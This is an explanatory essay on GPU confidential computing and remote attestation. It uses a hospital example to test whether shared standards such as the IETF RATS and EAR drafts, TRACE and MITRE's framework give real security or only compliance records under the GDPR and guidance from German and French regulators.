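# Shared confidential-computing standards for GPUs: real security or compliance assurance?

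## How a GPU proves it is protected, and how to tell security from compliance

Confidential computing lets people run programs on someone else's computer without its operator being able to read or change the data while the processor works on it. Intel and AMD build the feature into server CPUs. NVIDIA brought it to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, with its Hopper generation, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now lists it for Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Chip makers and cloud companies are agreeing on common ways for such a GPU to prove to a remote customer that its protected mode is on. Supporters expect this to keep private data and AI models safe from whoever runs the data centre, while critics expect it mostly to produce records that satisfy auditors and data-protection law. These views are compatible, because the same signed report from a chip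 can be used to keep an attacker out or merely be filed, depending on what people build around it.

### Data in use and the hardware that guards it

Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, or in use in memory while a processor works on it. Encrypting data at rest and in transit is routine, but data in use is harder to protect because an ordinary program needs readable data to work on. On a normal cloud server, software called a hypervisor divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, and whoever controls it can copy a customer's data out of memory.

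Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data that stays encrypted, would solve this, but it is slow and does not by itself prove that the right computation took place. Confidential computing relies on hardware instead. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, defines it in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as computing inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor where outsiders, including the machine's operating system, administrators and owner, cannot see or change the data, or change the code. "Attested" means that the hardware can send a distant party a signed report of what it is and what firmware and software it started with.

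The consortium wants to make breaking into a TEE no longer an "economically or logically viable attack" for the operator, but it does not promise absolute security. Its threat model, which defines the attacks it does and does not cover, excludes electron-microscope probes, tampering during chip manufacture and denial of service.

On current servers, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the CPU encrypts under a key that the hypervisor cannot access. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A GPU is outside this protection, and an attacker could tap the connection to it. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the CVM. But Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the CVM holds all the sensitive data before the GPU receives any and has full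 rights to configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection.

### A hospital, a rented GPU and a key

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise its patient records. It owns no suitable GPUs, so it rents a server from a cloud company, with a CVM and one NVIDIA H100, a Hopper chip. It packs an openly available model into a software image, encrypts the records and uploads both. The hospital keeps the decryption key on its premises in a key broker, a program that releases secrets only under conditions the hospital sets.

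*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives nearly the same example, a healthcare system that sends records to a machine only after confirming that the machine is in a good state. It also supplies a common vocabulary, in which the rented machine is the attester and its signed report is evidence. A verifier evaluates the evidence and issues an attestation result. The hospital's broker, which acts on that result, is the relying party.

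The cloud company's staff switch the GPU into confidential mode and reset it. As the chip starts, boot code that nobody can alter after manufacture begins a chain of checks that allows each piece of firmware to run only if NVIDIA has signed it. The hospital has to trust NVIDIA to have written that boot code correctly and to sign only sound firmware. If the staff leave the GPU in ordinary mode, a later check reveals it, so the hospital doesn't have to take their word that confidential mode is on.

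Meanwhile, the CPU starts the CVM, encrypts its memory and takes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software first loaded into it. For these steps the hospital trusts Intel or AMD, and often the cloud company as well. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI observes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that cloud companies typically supply the firmware that starts the CVM and often do not let customers review it. ANSSI knew of no cloud offering that let a customer check a CVM's whole chain from firmware to application.

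The GPU takes fingerprints of this kind of its own firmware and settings, a process called measurement. NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each chip at the factory and issues a matching certificate. Gu and colleagues inferred from the H100's certificates and drivers that it combines this secret with the firmware fingerprints to derive a signing key. To request a report, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that the GPU must include so that nobody can replay an old report. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 records, each holding the fingerprint of one component.

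The secret stored in the chip is the root of trust, and every later signature depends on it. The hospital trusts that NVIDIA and its suppliers have not leaked a copy and that nobody has extracted it from the chip. The hospital also has to accept that a report describes a single moment. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence.

Software in the CVM now sends the CPU's evidence and the GPU's evidence to the broker. Checking the two together is called composite attestation. In May 2026 the software company Red Hat described a working version, in which its verifier checks the CPU evidence itself and passes the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. Gu and colleagues traced the GPU check in a verifier that runs inside the CVM. This verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, using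 its own stored copy of the root because a tampered driver could supply a false one. It asks NVIDIA whether any of the certificates is no longer valid. Then it compares each fingerprint with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware. NVIDIA therefore makes the chip, vouches for its identity, publishes the reference values and, in Red Hat's version, also checks the GPU evidence.

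The result goes to the broker, which checks it against the hospital's policy. Under Red Hat's default policy, the broker releases the key only if the result is positive for both the CPU and the GPU; otherwise it returns an error and the records stay encrypted. The hospital is trusting its own staff to fill in the list of expected values for the CPU side correctly, because that list starts out empty. It is also trusting whoever runs the broker. ANSSI warns that cloud customers often use the cloud company's own key-management service, in which case the keys are held by the company the hospital wanted to shut out.

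Once it has the key, the CVM decrypts the records in its protected memory, re-encrypts them under a key it shares with the GPU, and places them in a bounce buffer, which is a stretch of ordinary memory. A cloud administrator who looks there sees encrypted records. The GPU fetches the records, decrypts them inside its own protected memory and runs the model, and the summaries travel back the same way. The records have to be readable inside the GPU, so the hospital relies on the chip's packaging to keep probes out. Larger jobs also depend on the links between GPUs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) reports that data passes between GPUs unencrypted on eight-GPU Hopper machines, whereas Blackwell encrypts those links.

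The hospital must trust its own application throughout. NVIDIA warns in its deployment guide that confidential computing does not protect against flaws in the software inside the CVM. A model server without access controls will give patient records to anyone who requests them, even if the machine passes attestation.

### Two claims about one mechanism

Vendors tend to promote this procedure for both security and compliance. Nertney and Mandakolathur list both privacy concerns and government regulation as reasons to adopt it. In a post about Blackwell, NVIDIA tells organisations that they can "secure their AI workloads and data, and stay compliant to regulation".

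The security claim is that an attacker who would have obtained the records now fails. The compliance claim is that the hospital can show a regulator, auditor or customer that it met a duty. The hospital gets both if its broker withholds the key from unverified machines and logs every decision. It gets only security if the broker withholds the key but nobody keeps the logs, or if no rule covers data in use.

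The hospital can easily achieve compliance without security. For example, it could turn on confidential mode and file a signed report every month, but leave the decryption key in a settings file that the cloud company's administrators can open. The reports would be genuine, but the administrators could read the records as easily as before. If software collects reports that nobody checks and no auditor wants, the hospital gets neither security nor compliance.

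Older standards show that compliance can improve security, but also that an organisation can meet every requirement an auditor checks and remain open to attack. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, cite earlier work finding that the payment-card industry's data standard could reduce card fraud, although only 32.4% of organisations fully complied in 2022. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, looked for security problems that would remain under perfect compliance and identified 148 across three standards. Their partner organisations assessed 49 of these and confirmed 36 in their own systems.

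### Measuring the security gain

A common way to value a safeguard is by how far it reduces expected loss, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* sets out that rule for the Gordon–Loeb model, a standard model of security spending. Split by type of attacker, it gives the security gain:

$$G=\sum_i P_i \times \left(s_i^{\text{without}}-s_i^{\text{with}}\right)\times L_i$$

For each attacker type *i*, *P* is the probability of an attack in a given period, the two *s* terms are the attacker's success rates without and with the mechanism, and *L* is the loss if the attack succeeds.

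ANSSI distinguishes four types of attacker: another tenant on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or anyone who can obtain or extort its keys. The hospital must also consider outsiders who attack its application over the internet. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. They cover one year and assume a loss of €10 million in every case.

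| Attacker (all figures invented) | P(attack) | Success without | Success with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider attacking the application | 5% | 40% | 40% | €0 |
| Another tenant | 1% | 10% | 2% | €8,000 |
| Malicious administrator | 2% | 90% | 20% | €140,000 |
| Physical attacker | 0.1% | 90% | 60% | €3,000 |
| Manufacturer or holder of its keys | 0.05% | 90% | 90% | €0 |
| **Total** | | | | **€151,000** |

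The hospital's expected loss falls by €151,000, from €403,500 to €252,500. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the administrator, and none comes from the most likely attacker. If administrators attack ten times less often than the table assumes, the reduction shrinks to €25,000. If the broker releases the key whatever the report contains, a malicious administrator can start the workload outside the TEE. The administrator's success rate then returns to 90% and the reduction shrinks to €11,000, though the auditor's monthly reports could look exactly the same.

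For simplicity, the formula assumes a fixed probability of attack. The gain is larger if an administrator who expects to fail doesn't try, and smaller if the administrator attacks the hospital's application instead. The formula also omits the mechanism's cost. Avoiding a fine through good records counts as compliance assurance, because no attacker has failed.

Different kinds of evidence inform different terms. A specification's threat model identifies the attackers whose success rate the mechanism is meant to lower. Legal texts and control mappings, which match a product's features to the requirements of a standard, contain nothing about success rates, though the size of possible fines helps in estimating the loss. A formal proof can show that an attacker who tampers with messages will fail, if the mathematical model matches the product. Hardware examinations and laboratory attacks help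 in estimating the success rate with the mechanism in place. A successful laboratory attack shows that someone with that equipment and access can succeed, but not how many such people will try. Deployments and surveys can show whether anyone acts on a failed check, and so whether the "success with" column applies. There is little substitute for records of real incidents when estimating the probability of attack.

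### The attack, enforcement and independence tests

Good figures for most of these terms are scarce, but three simpler questions can be put to any specification, product or experiment.

A protection passes the attack test if some realistic attacker who would have succeeded without it now fails, which means that at least one row in the formula is above zero. ANSSI recommends turning CVMs on because they make attacks by other tenants and simple memory reads by administrators harder, but judges them not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. The result depends on the hosting arrangement as well as the attacker. When an AI company rents a whole dedicated host, NVIDIA places the infrastructure owner outside the trust boundary and leaves the tenant's own administrators inside it.

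The enforcement test is whether a failed report stops anything. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways for attestation to fail: the verifier rejects the evidence, the relying party's policy rejects the result, or nobody can reach the verifier. A design passes if the key stays locked in all three cases. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, the open-source broker Trustee, which Red Hat packages, by default refuses any request without valid evidence from a TEE. Intel (2026) documents similar behaviour in its own attestation service, which issues no result for a combined CPU and GPU check while NVIDIA's verifier is down. That protects the records but halts the hospital's work, so a busy IT department will be somewhat tempted to add an exception.

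The GPU has its own safeguard, but it looks weaker than withholding the key, which the hospital controls from outside the rented machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that programs may run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. In the sequence that Gu and colleagues traced, however, the user switches the GPU to its "ready" state after the check, so software that skipped the check could presumably do the same.

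The independence test is whether the relying party can check without trusting the party being checked. The hospital can pass this test for the cloud company, because Intel or AMD and NVIDIA hold the root keys behind the evidence and the hospital runs the broker. It loses that independence if it uses the cloud company's key service or accepts start-up firmware that it cannot inspect. The hospital does not pass the test for NVIDIA. Intel offers a local verifier that replaces the call to NVIDIA's service, but this verifier still takes its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Some of that dependence is inherent in the method, since a verifier normally has to trust the manufacturer to vouch for the device. A hospital worried about a curious administrator may find the dependence acceptable, but a defence ministry that fears a foreign government could force the manufacturer to cooperate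 probably would not.

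## What the shared standards specify and what they leave out

The hospital's broker has to judge one report from an Intel or AMD processor and another from an NVIDIA GPU, and the makers designed those reports separately. Cloud companies often add their own formats. Without common rules, the hospital would need different checking code for each combination of chip and cloud, and many organisations would skip a check that takes so much work to build. Standards bodies and chip makers are therefore writing shared specifications. These record what engineers from competing companies agreed a report should contain and which attackers they had in mind, but they cannot show that a particular chip follows them.

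### Roles, formats and wiring

The RATS architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) defines the roles of attester, verifier and relying party, but doesn't specify a file format. Birkholz and colleagues describe evidence as signed measurements that either support or refute a claim of trustworthiness once someone evaluates them. A valid signature therefore doesn't establish that a machine is trustworthy, since one with dangerously old firmware can still produce a genuine report.

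Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver results. In the passport model, the rented machine obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and has a verifier assess it, as the hospital's broker does. The passport model suits record-keeping because the machine can show the same result to a key broker in the morning and an auditor in the afternoon. In the background-check model, someone is normally about to make a decision when the evidence arrives.

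The Entity Attestation Token (EAT), also an IETF standard, is a signed list of statements called claims, such as that debugging is off. EAT Attestation Results (EAR), still a draft, adapts EAT to carry a verifier's judgement. An EAR token gives each component a status such as "affirming". It can also include a trustworthiness vector, a set of separate scores for matters such as hardware, configuration and executable files. IETF's *Attestation Results* (2026), another draft, defines this vector. EAR standardises where a relying party finds the judgement, but each verifier's policy determines what a machine must do to receive a favourable one.

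Devices also need a standard way to produce evidence in the first place. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, builds a chain of secrets while the chip starts:

$$K_{n+1}=F\big(K_n,\;H(\text{layer}_{n+1})\big)$$

Here *K*₀ is the secret the manufacturer put into the chip, *H* computes the fingerprint of the next piece of firmware, and *F* is a one-way function. Each layer derives the next layer's secret and then makes its own inaccessible. An attacker who alters a layer changes its fingerprint, ends up with a different secret and cannot sign as the original firmware. But anyone who extracts *K*₀ can compute every later secret for any firmware they want to pretend is running. DICE also doesn't protect against a bug in firmware the manufacturer approved, because the verifier expects that firmware's fingerprint.

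The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the standards group DMTF, covers the exchange in which a host sends a nonce and a device returns its certificates and signed measurements. The two can then agree on keys for an encrypted session. SPDM largely lets manufacturers choose what to measure. The Open Compute Project, through which data-centre operators share hardware designs, has a device profile of EAT that removes some of the remaining options. Designers combine these standards. For example, OpenPRoT, an open-source project for root-of-trust firmware, builds on RATS, EAT, DICE, SPDM and CoRIM, a draft format for the reference values that verifiers compare measurements against.

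Two further standards protect the connection between processor and GPU, which normally uses PCIe. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the packets on that connection and detects tampering. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs which devices may access a CVM's protected memory. The CVM first checks the device's identity and measurements over SPDM, and the device locks its configuration. If the CVM accepts the results, the device may then read and write the protected memory directly, without a bounce buffer. If the locked configuration changes, the device must enter an error state and lose that access. IDE covers only PCIe, so the wires between a processor and its memory chips and NVIDIA's own links between GPUs need other protection.

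AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra in 2022 as an open design for a root of trust, a small block that chip makers can build into their own processors and GPUs. The block starts the chip securely, derives DICE keys and signs measurements. Because the design is published, outsiders can check it for mistakes. But buyers have no easy way to confirm that a finished chip matches the design, and the manufacturer still controls the certificates.

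### One result for a CPU and its GPUs

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a format that joins many of these pieces. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a single EAR token for a CVM on an Intel TDX processor and its NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The July 2026 version is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit and that lapses after six months. The IETF listed the May version, by Kostal and colleagues, as an individual submission with no publication stream and no recorded consensus.

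The token begins with an issuer, a period of validity and an overall status, followed by one section for the Intel hardware, one for the CVM's operating system and one for each GPU. The Intel section contains fingerprints of Intel's TDX module and of the CVM's initial contents. It also includes a claim about whether debug mode is on, since debug mode would let the host read the CVM's private memory, along with the processor's patch status and any Intel security advisories that explain it. The operating-system section covers secure boot, kernel debugging and the acceptance of test-signed programs.

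For each GPU, the verifier records whether the signature, certificates and nonce were valid and whether it could fetch NVIDIA's reference values. It sorts the GPU's components into those that matched their reference values, those that did not and those for which it found none. A claim about purpose distinguishes a GPU that uses a bounce buffer from one that uses TDISP, so nobody can pass off a result for one as a result for the other.

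Kostal and colleagues separate the facts that came from the chip from the verifier's conclusions, so a hospital can apply a stricter policy than the verifier did. The token can also carry a public key from inside the CVM. The hospital's broker would encrypt the records' decryption key with that public key, so only software in the CVM could decrypt it.

The operating-system section includes a "compliance status" claim. In the sample token, its value is "azure-compliant-cvm-guestvm", which means that the CVM's operating system meets a baseline Microsoft defined for Azure. This baseline involves no law or outside standard, but an auditor reading quickly could easily assume that "compliant" refers to one.

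In the draft, Kostal and colleagues expect a relying party to release secrets only when the verifier has established that every component is trusted and that all of them belong together, but the detailed rules are looser. The text still contains a note to check the latest definition of the overall status, with the lowest result among the components given as the "current preference". The claim that the components are provably bound to each other is optional, and "unknown" is one of its three permitted values. The draft contains no procedure for establishing the binding. A broker that read only the overall status could therefore release the key to a CPU and a GPU that nobody had shown to be connected.

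The sample token has a similar problem. Its overall status and its Intel section are both "affirming", yet the Intel section gives the processor's patch status as "OutOfDate" and lists two security advisories. The GPU section is also "affirming", although the token lists the GPU's fuses and some of its firmware among the components without a reference value. The token is plainly an illustration, since one field identifies a Hopper chip and others refer to Blackwell, so it isn't evidence about any real machine. It does show that an affirming token in this format can contain warnings that a broker will miss unless its policy checks for them. There can be good reasons to tolerate an old patch for a few weeks while a cloud company updates thousands of servers, but the hospital should decide whether to do so.

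The sample is valid for eight hours. Kostal and colleagues state that a result reflects the machine's state only at the moment the machine produced the evidence, and they assume the hardware stays the same afterwards. The cloud company must block any attempt to plug in another GPU while the machine runs. Kostal and colleagues also assume that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. The hospital's single H100 fits that assumption, but a model too large for one GPU usually needs fast links between several. The draft's trust model does not yet cover such jobs.

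Between May and July, the draft changed the prefix of a group of claims from "azurevm" to "tpm", after the security module that supplies the measurements. The new names would suit other clouds better, though the definitions still refer to Azure virtual machines. The draft still does not cover AMD processors or any GPUs except NVIDIA's.

### Which accelerators can attest

The restriction to NVIDIA largely reflects what is on sale, because there is much less public evidence that other makers' accelerators can attest.

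Google has a hardened platform for its own AI chips (TPUs), starting with the sixth generation, Trillium, and uses it for Private AI Compute. Google calls the protection "comparable to a typical TEE". The trusted machines run only attested workloads and check each other. Because Google designed the chips and runs the service, a customer worried about Google itself gets less independence than the hospital gets by renting an NVIDIA chip from a separate cloud company.

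AMD's position is less clear. AMD (2026) advertised "advanced security" when it launched its MI400 GPUs in July 2026, but that phrase does not necessarily include attestation. AMD also promotes the series for virtualisation and partitioning, which divide a GPU among users but do not by themselves keep the operator out of their workloads. A diagram in AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026) shows accelerators connecting as "TDISP-based endpoints", which suggests AMD is preparing its processors to accept attested accelerators from any manufacturer. Intel contributes a processor but no GPU to the composite draft.

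In the composite draft, "cross-vendor" therefore means only one CPU maker and one GPU maker. The broader specifications discussed below add more CPU makers, including AMD and Arm, but NVIDIA is the only GPU maker they name. Large companies that work together can still depend on the same GPU supplier. For example, NVIDIA reports that Apple's Private Cloud Compute now uses Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode as it expands to Google Cloud. If researchers found a serious flaw in NVIDIA's root of trust, the hospital could not simply move to another maker's GPU and keep its existing checks.

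### TRACE and the record of what ran

Attestation mostly describes how a machine started. The IETF draft *RATS and Behavioral Evidence* (2026) lists what a successful check does not show: what the machine will do next, whether it will follow a particular policy, and what it did. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt to record some of this for AI agents, programs that let a model use software tools.

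The confidential-computing company OPAQUE and its partners introduced TRACE at an industry conference in June 2026. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE to the foundation. It named AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi as TRACE's developers, while TII (2026) describes Microsoft as a supporter and the other four as founding collaborators. TRACE supports NVIDIA's H100, but NVIDIA is not among the named backers.

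The arrangements are still unsettled. The Linux Foundation first announced that an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, would host the technical work. The foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition from their statements, according to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026). The foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, and a download does not show that anyone produced a record or checked one.

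*TRACE* (2026), the project's description of version 0.1, calls it a developer preview that may change incompatibly before version 1.0. The sample record there is for an agent that processes payments. It contains:

- the agent's identity, and the name, version and weights fingerprint of its model;
- the TEE, here AMD SEV-SNP, with a fingerprint of what started in it;
- the fingerprint of a policy file, with its mode set to "enforce";
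- the label "confidential" for the data, and a fingerprint of a log of three tool calls;
- details of how somebody built the software;
- a verifier's status, "affirming", and a link to a public register to which people can only add.

A signature covers the whole record, so an operator who edited the logs to hide a forbidden tool call would have to make the edited record match both the signature and the register. This is a real obstacle for an attacker trying to cover their tracks, provided the log was accurate when the software created it.

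The record supports much weaker conclusions about the agent's conduct. Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, explains that the record can confirm that a given workload ran under the recorded conditions, but not that the model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. It leaves out the model's internal reasoning and does not protect a TEE against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as timing. Even a policy that permits everything has a valid fingerprint, and "confidential" is only a label that a person or program chose. An auditor needs the log itself to find out what the three tool calls did.

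The sample has no entry for a GPU. *TRACE* lists Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and the H100 as supported platforms, and the project plans general GPU support in version 0.2. A related program, which the project calls its reference implementation, enforces policy when an agent calls a tool. That program could stop a harmful action, whereas the record arrives afterwards. A hospital that wanted more than a record could have its broker refuse further keys to any agent that failed to produce a valid record.

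### MITRE's framework and its trust anchors

MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the federal government, has drafted a more demanding scheme with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) object that most attestation checks a machine when it starts and then assumes nothing changes. They divide evidence into three layers (the platform, the software image and the software's behaviour while it runs) and let an organisation choose how many to check.

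| Depth | What the verifier checks | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The TEE is genuine and its firmware is acceptable | Minimum for confidential computing |
| Workload | Also, the loaded software matches an approved list | "Suitable for compliance-driven deployments" |
| Full | Also, the operating system and programs still behave as expected | Required for high-security AI workloads and other demanding uses |

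In this scheme, the middle depth is enough for compliance-driven work but not for high-security AI work. It is still a real safeguard because it would detect an administrator loading a doctored version of the hospital's software, though it would miss an intruder who broke into the approved software an hour later. The table's last column is guidance, and Spina and colleagues report no experiment measuring how much the extra depth reduces successful attacks.

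At full depth, the checks repeat every 60 seconds by default. Spina and colleagues recommend releasing keys only after a machine passes, and revoking them if it fails any check or sends no evidence for two intervals. An intruder could still copy many patient records in a minute or two, and revoking a key does not protect records that the CVM has already decrypted. But the hospital would be exposed for far less time than under an eight-hour token with no further checks.

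The repeated checks cover the CVM much better than the GPU. They can detect changes to the operating system's core, unexpected programs and forbidden network connections, but the makers have not yet standardised comparable evidence of what a GPU is doing. Full depth therefore adds little direct evidence about the GPU that runs the model.

Spina and colleagues want a separate report from every GPU, so a machine with eight H100s produces eight. Where the hospital's policy requires GPU attestation, the whole machine fails if one report is bad. The GPU's nonce must come from the same inputs as the CPU's, for example the verifier's random challenge and a fingerprint of the connection's public key. The verifier can then recompute both nonces and reject a GPU report left over from another session. The composite draft allows a shared nonce but does not require one. A shared nonce does not prove that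 the two chips are in the same machine, because a dishonest host might forward the request to a GPU elsewhere. The GPU section of MITRE's framework is informative rather than mandatory, so an implementer can ignore it and still follow the rest.

The framework's most useful idea for the independence test is to label trust anchors by whom the relying party has to trust. A *silicon-rooted* anchor is a certificate chain that ends with the chip maker, with no running service in between. A *provider-mediated* anchor also involves the cloud company, and a *vendor-service-mediated* anchor involves an online service run by the chip maker. One machine can use more than one type. In Red Hat's working version of the hospital's set-up, the CPU evidence could qualify as silicon-rooted, but the GPU evidence goes through NVIDIA's online service.

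Spina and colleagues decline to rank the anchors because the right choice depends on whom the customer distrusts. They expect some customers to accept only silicon-rooted evidence, including end users who did not choose the cloud company and customers with highly regulated workloads who cannot trust it. A hospital with that policy would have to reject a verdict from NVIDIA's service and check the GPU's certificates itself.

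The threat model covers a malicious insider at the cloud company who fully controls the hypervisor, host operating system, network and disks. It excludes physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package or probing its circuits, and leaves them to the cloud company's physical security. The hospital therefore relies on the cloud company to stop its own staff from opening the server. The hospital would normally learn about the locks and guards from an audit certificate, so against an insider with physical access it has a compliance record instead of the technical barrier it might have expected. The framework also has an annex on compliance, which matches attestation evidence to individual controls.

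### Does a common format raise security?

Kostal and colleagues argue that a common format lets relying parties apply their own policies "without custom parsing or translation", even when they use several verifiers. Easier checks should persuade more organisations to make them, and an organisation that dislikes its verifier could switch to another. The opposing argument is that a format only specifies how claims are written, and that a flaw in a shared standard will affect everyone who uses it.

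The saving could matter a good deal. In the invented figures for the hospital, withholding the key from machines that failed the check was worth €140,000 a year. If 20 of 100 such hospitals enforce the check under separate formats, and 5% of those have faulty checking code in any year, then 19 are protected on average, with a combined gain of €2.66 million. If 50 enforce it under a common format, but all use the same code, which has a 20% chance of a serious fault, the average rises to 40 protected hospitals and €5.6 million. Under these assumptions, the common format protects more hospitals on average unless the chance of a shared fault exceeds 62%.

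Even if the common format protects more hospitals on average, all 50 would lose their protection together in one year out of five. A health ministry might consider that worse than regular separate failures. Shared code does attract more reviewers, though, and one repair fixes it for everybody. The case for the common format depends heavily on the increase from 20 to 50, which is a guess because none of these specifications comes with data on how many more organisations would enforce a check.

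The choice of verifiers is limited. In the composite draft, the GPU's status and scores come from a token that NVIDIA's verifier produces, so a hospital could replace the company that assembles the combined result and still rely on NVIDIA's assessment of its own chip. Much of the danger of a shared flaw also exists already, because every verifier of an NVIDIA GPU relies on the same root certificate and reference values, whatever format it writes.

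The objection that a common format standardizes only the wording is mostly right about the current composite draft. Two verifiers could both report "affirming" after applying very different policies, and an auditor who files the tokens would not see the difference. A common format is still likely to improve security where a broker reads the detailed claims and withholds the key if they are wrong. The draft could make this easier by requiring proof that the CPU and GPU belong together, and by barring an "affirming" status for out-of-date firmware unless the relying party has agreed to accept such firmware.

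## What the law asks for and how much of it attestation can show

An auditor who receives the hospital's attestation results has to match them to a specific legal duty. Most privacy and security laws describe those duties broadly and never mention confidential computing, so the hospital has to argue that a signed report from a chip helps it meet those duties.

### The GDPR's general duties

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 32 requires organisations to protect personal data with "appropriate technical and organisational measures". These depend on the state of the art, the cost and the risk to the people the data describes. The article gives encryption as an example but doesn't say whether data in use needs it. Because the standard follows the state of the art, regulators could come to expect confidential computing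 as it becomes cheaper and more common, without any change to the text.

An attestation result is decent evidence that one safeguard was on at one moment. It can't show whether that safeguard was appropriate, which depends on the hospital's own assessment of the risks. Article 32 also covers availability, so a hospital that needs summaries in its emergency department would have to plan for times when the verifier is down.

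Article 28 of the GDPR governs the hospital's relationship with the cloud company. The hospital is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the cloud company is its processor. The hospital may use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees". The contract must require the company to follow the hospital's documented instructions, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends.

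Attestation supports the company's promise to keep administrators out of the records, but it does not show whether the company hired a subcontractor without permission or kept an old backup after the contract ended.

### What German and French authorities recommend

*Confidential Cloud Computing*, a resolution of 16 June 2025 by the conference of Germany's independent data-protection authorities (DSK), recommends confidential computing as an extra layer of defence. The DSK expects it to give valuable protection against other customers on the same hardware and against individual insiders, but advises organisations to assume that the cloud company itself can access the data.

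The DSK's main reason is that the technology was designed for a different problem, separating customers who share a machine, possibly including a customer who had gained administrator rights. Keeping data from the cloud company requires a much stronger threat model, because the company has physical access and many ways to manipulate its hardware and software. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes a TEE more favourably, as an area whose data no software can read except the application using it. That description covers only access by software, so it does not address the DSK's concern about hardware.

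The DSK also considers data secret from the cloud company only if the company can never learn or use the decryption key, and it expects the company to prove this. The proof must rule out the company replacing the customer's key with its own. The DSK is particularly wary of the moment when data passes from encrypted storage into encrypted memory, because the data may briefly be readable if the system changes keys then. In the hospital's set-up, the key change happens inside the CVM, where it should, but a packaged cloud service may do it somewhere the customer cannot inspect.

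The DSK thinks the technology can add a great deal of security if nobody attacks the hardware physically. The promised effect disappears if the company has to give a third party access to the machine or hand over keys stored in it. The authorities therefore want customers to check advertising against a specific threat model and document their conclusions. Attestation results alone would not meet that request, because they don't include the hospital's reasoning about whom it needs to keep out.

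France's ANSSI reaches a similar conclusion. It also notes that, as of October 2025, none of the main CPU platforms for confidential computing had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme under which laboratories test security products. There was also no Common Criteria profile for running code remotely in a TEE. An auditor who wanted independent assurance about the hardware had to rely on manufacturers' documents and on researchers looking for flaws.

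ANSSI is also sceptical of "confidential services", which cloud companies run for many customers at once. The company controls such a service completely, and customers cannot meaningfully attest it, so ANSSI advises treating it as cautiously as the ordinary version. "Bring your own key" offers still require the customer to trust the company to use the key properly. An auditor could easily accept either label as evidence of protection.

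Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has gone further and written confidential computing into an audit standard. Its C5 catalogue sets criteria for cloud companies, and independent auditors report on whether a company meets them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security adopted Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5:2026)*, the new edition has 168 criteria and applies to audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027.

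The consultancy KolTEQ summarises two criteria on confidential computing in *Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026). They require hardware-based TEEs, safeguards that prevent the provider from reading customers' data and keys, regular updates, and penetration tests after relevant events. Providers must also give customers a way to verify the TEE and the code in it. The criteria grade attestation from weak, where the provider manages it, to very strong, where the customer verifies it in a fully trusted environment. This grading comes close to the independence test. The hospital would learn much more from an auditor's report that stated the grade than from one that only noted that attestation existed.

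### Clouds outside Europe

The GDPR adds conditions when personal data leaves the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If authorities in the destination country can demand more access than European law considers necessary and proportionate, the exporter may need extra safeguards. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, has published guidance on which safeguards work. Its *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021) cover seven typical cases, including one much like the hospital's.

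In that case, a cloud company needs unencrypted data and is subject to such authorities. The EDPB wrote that, given the state of the art, it was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" to protect people's rights. Encrypting the data in transit and at rest would not be enough if the company held the keys. But the EDPB did not rule out that future technology could let the company do its work without access to unencrypted data.

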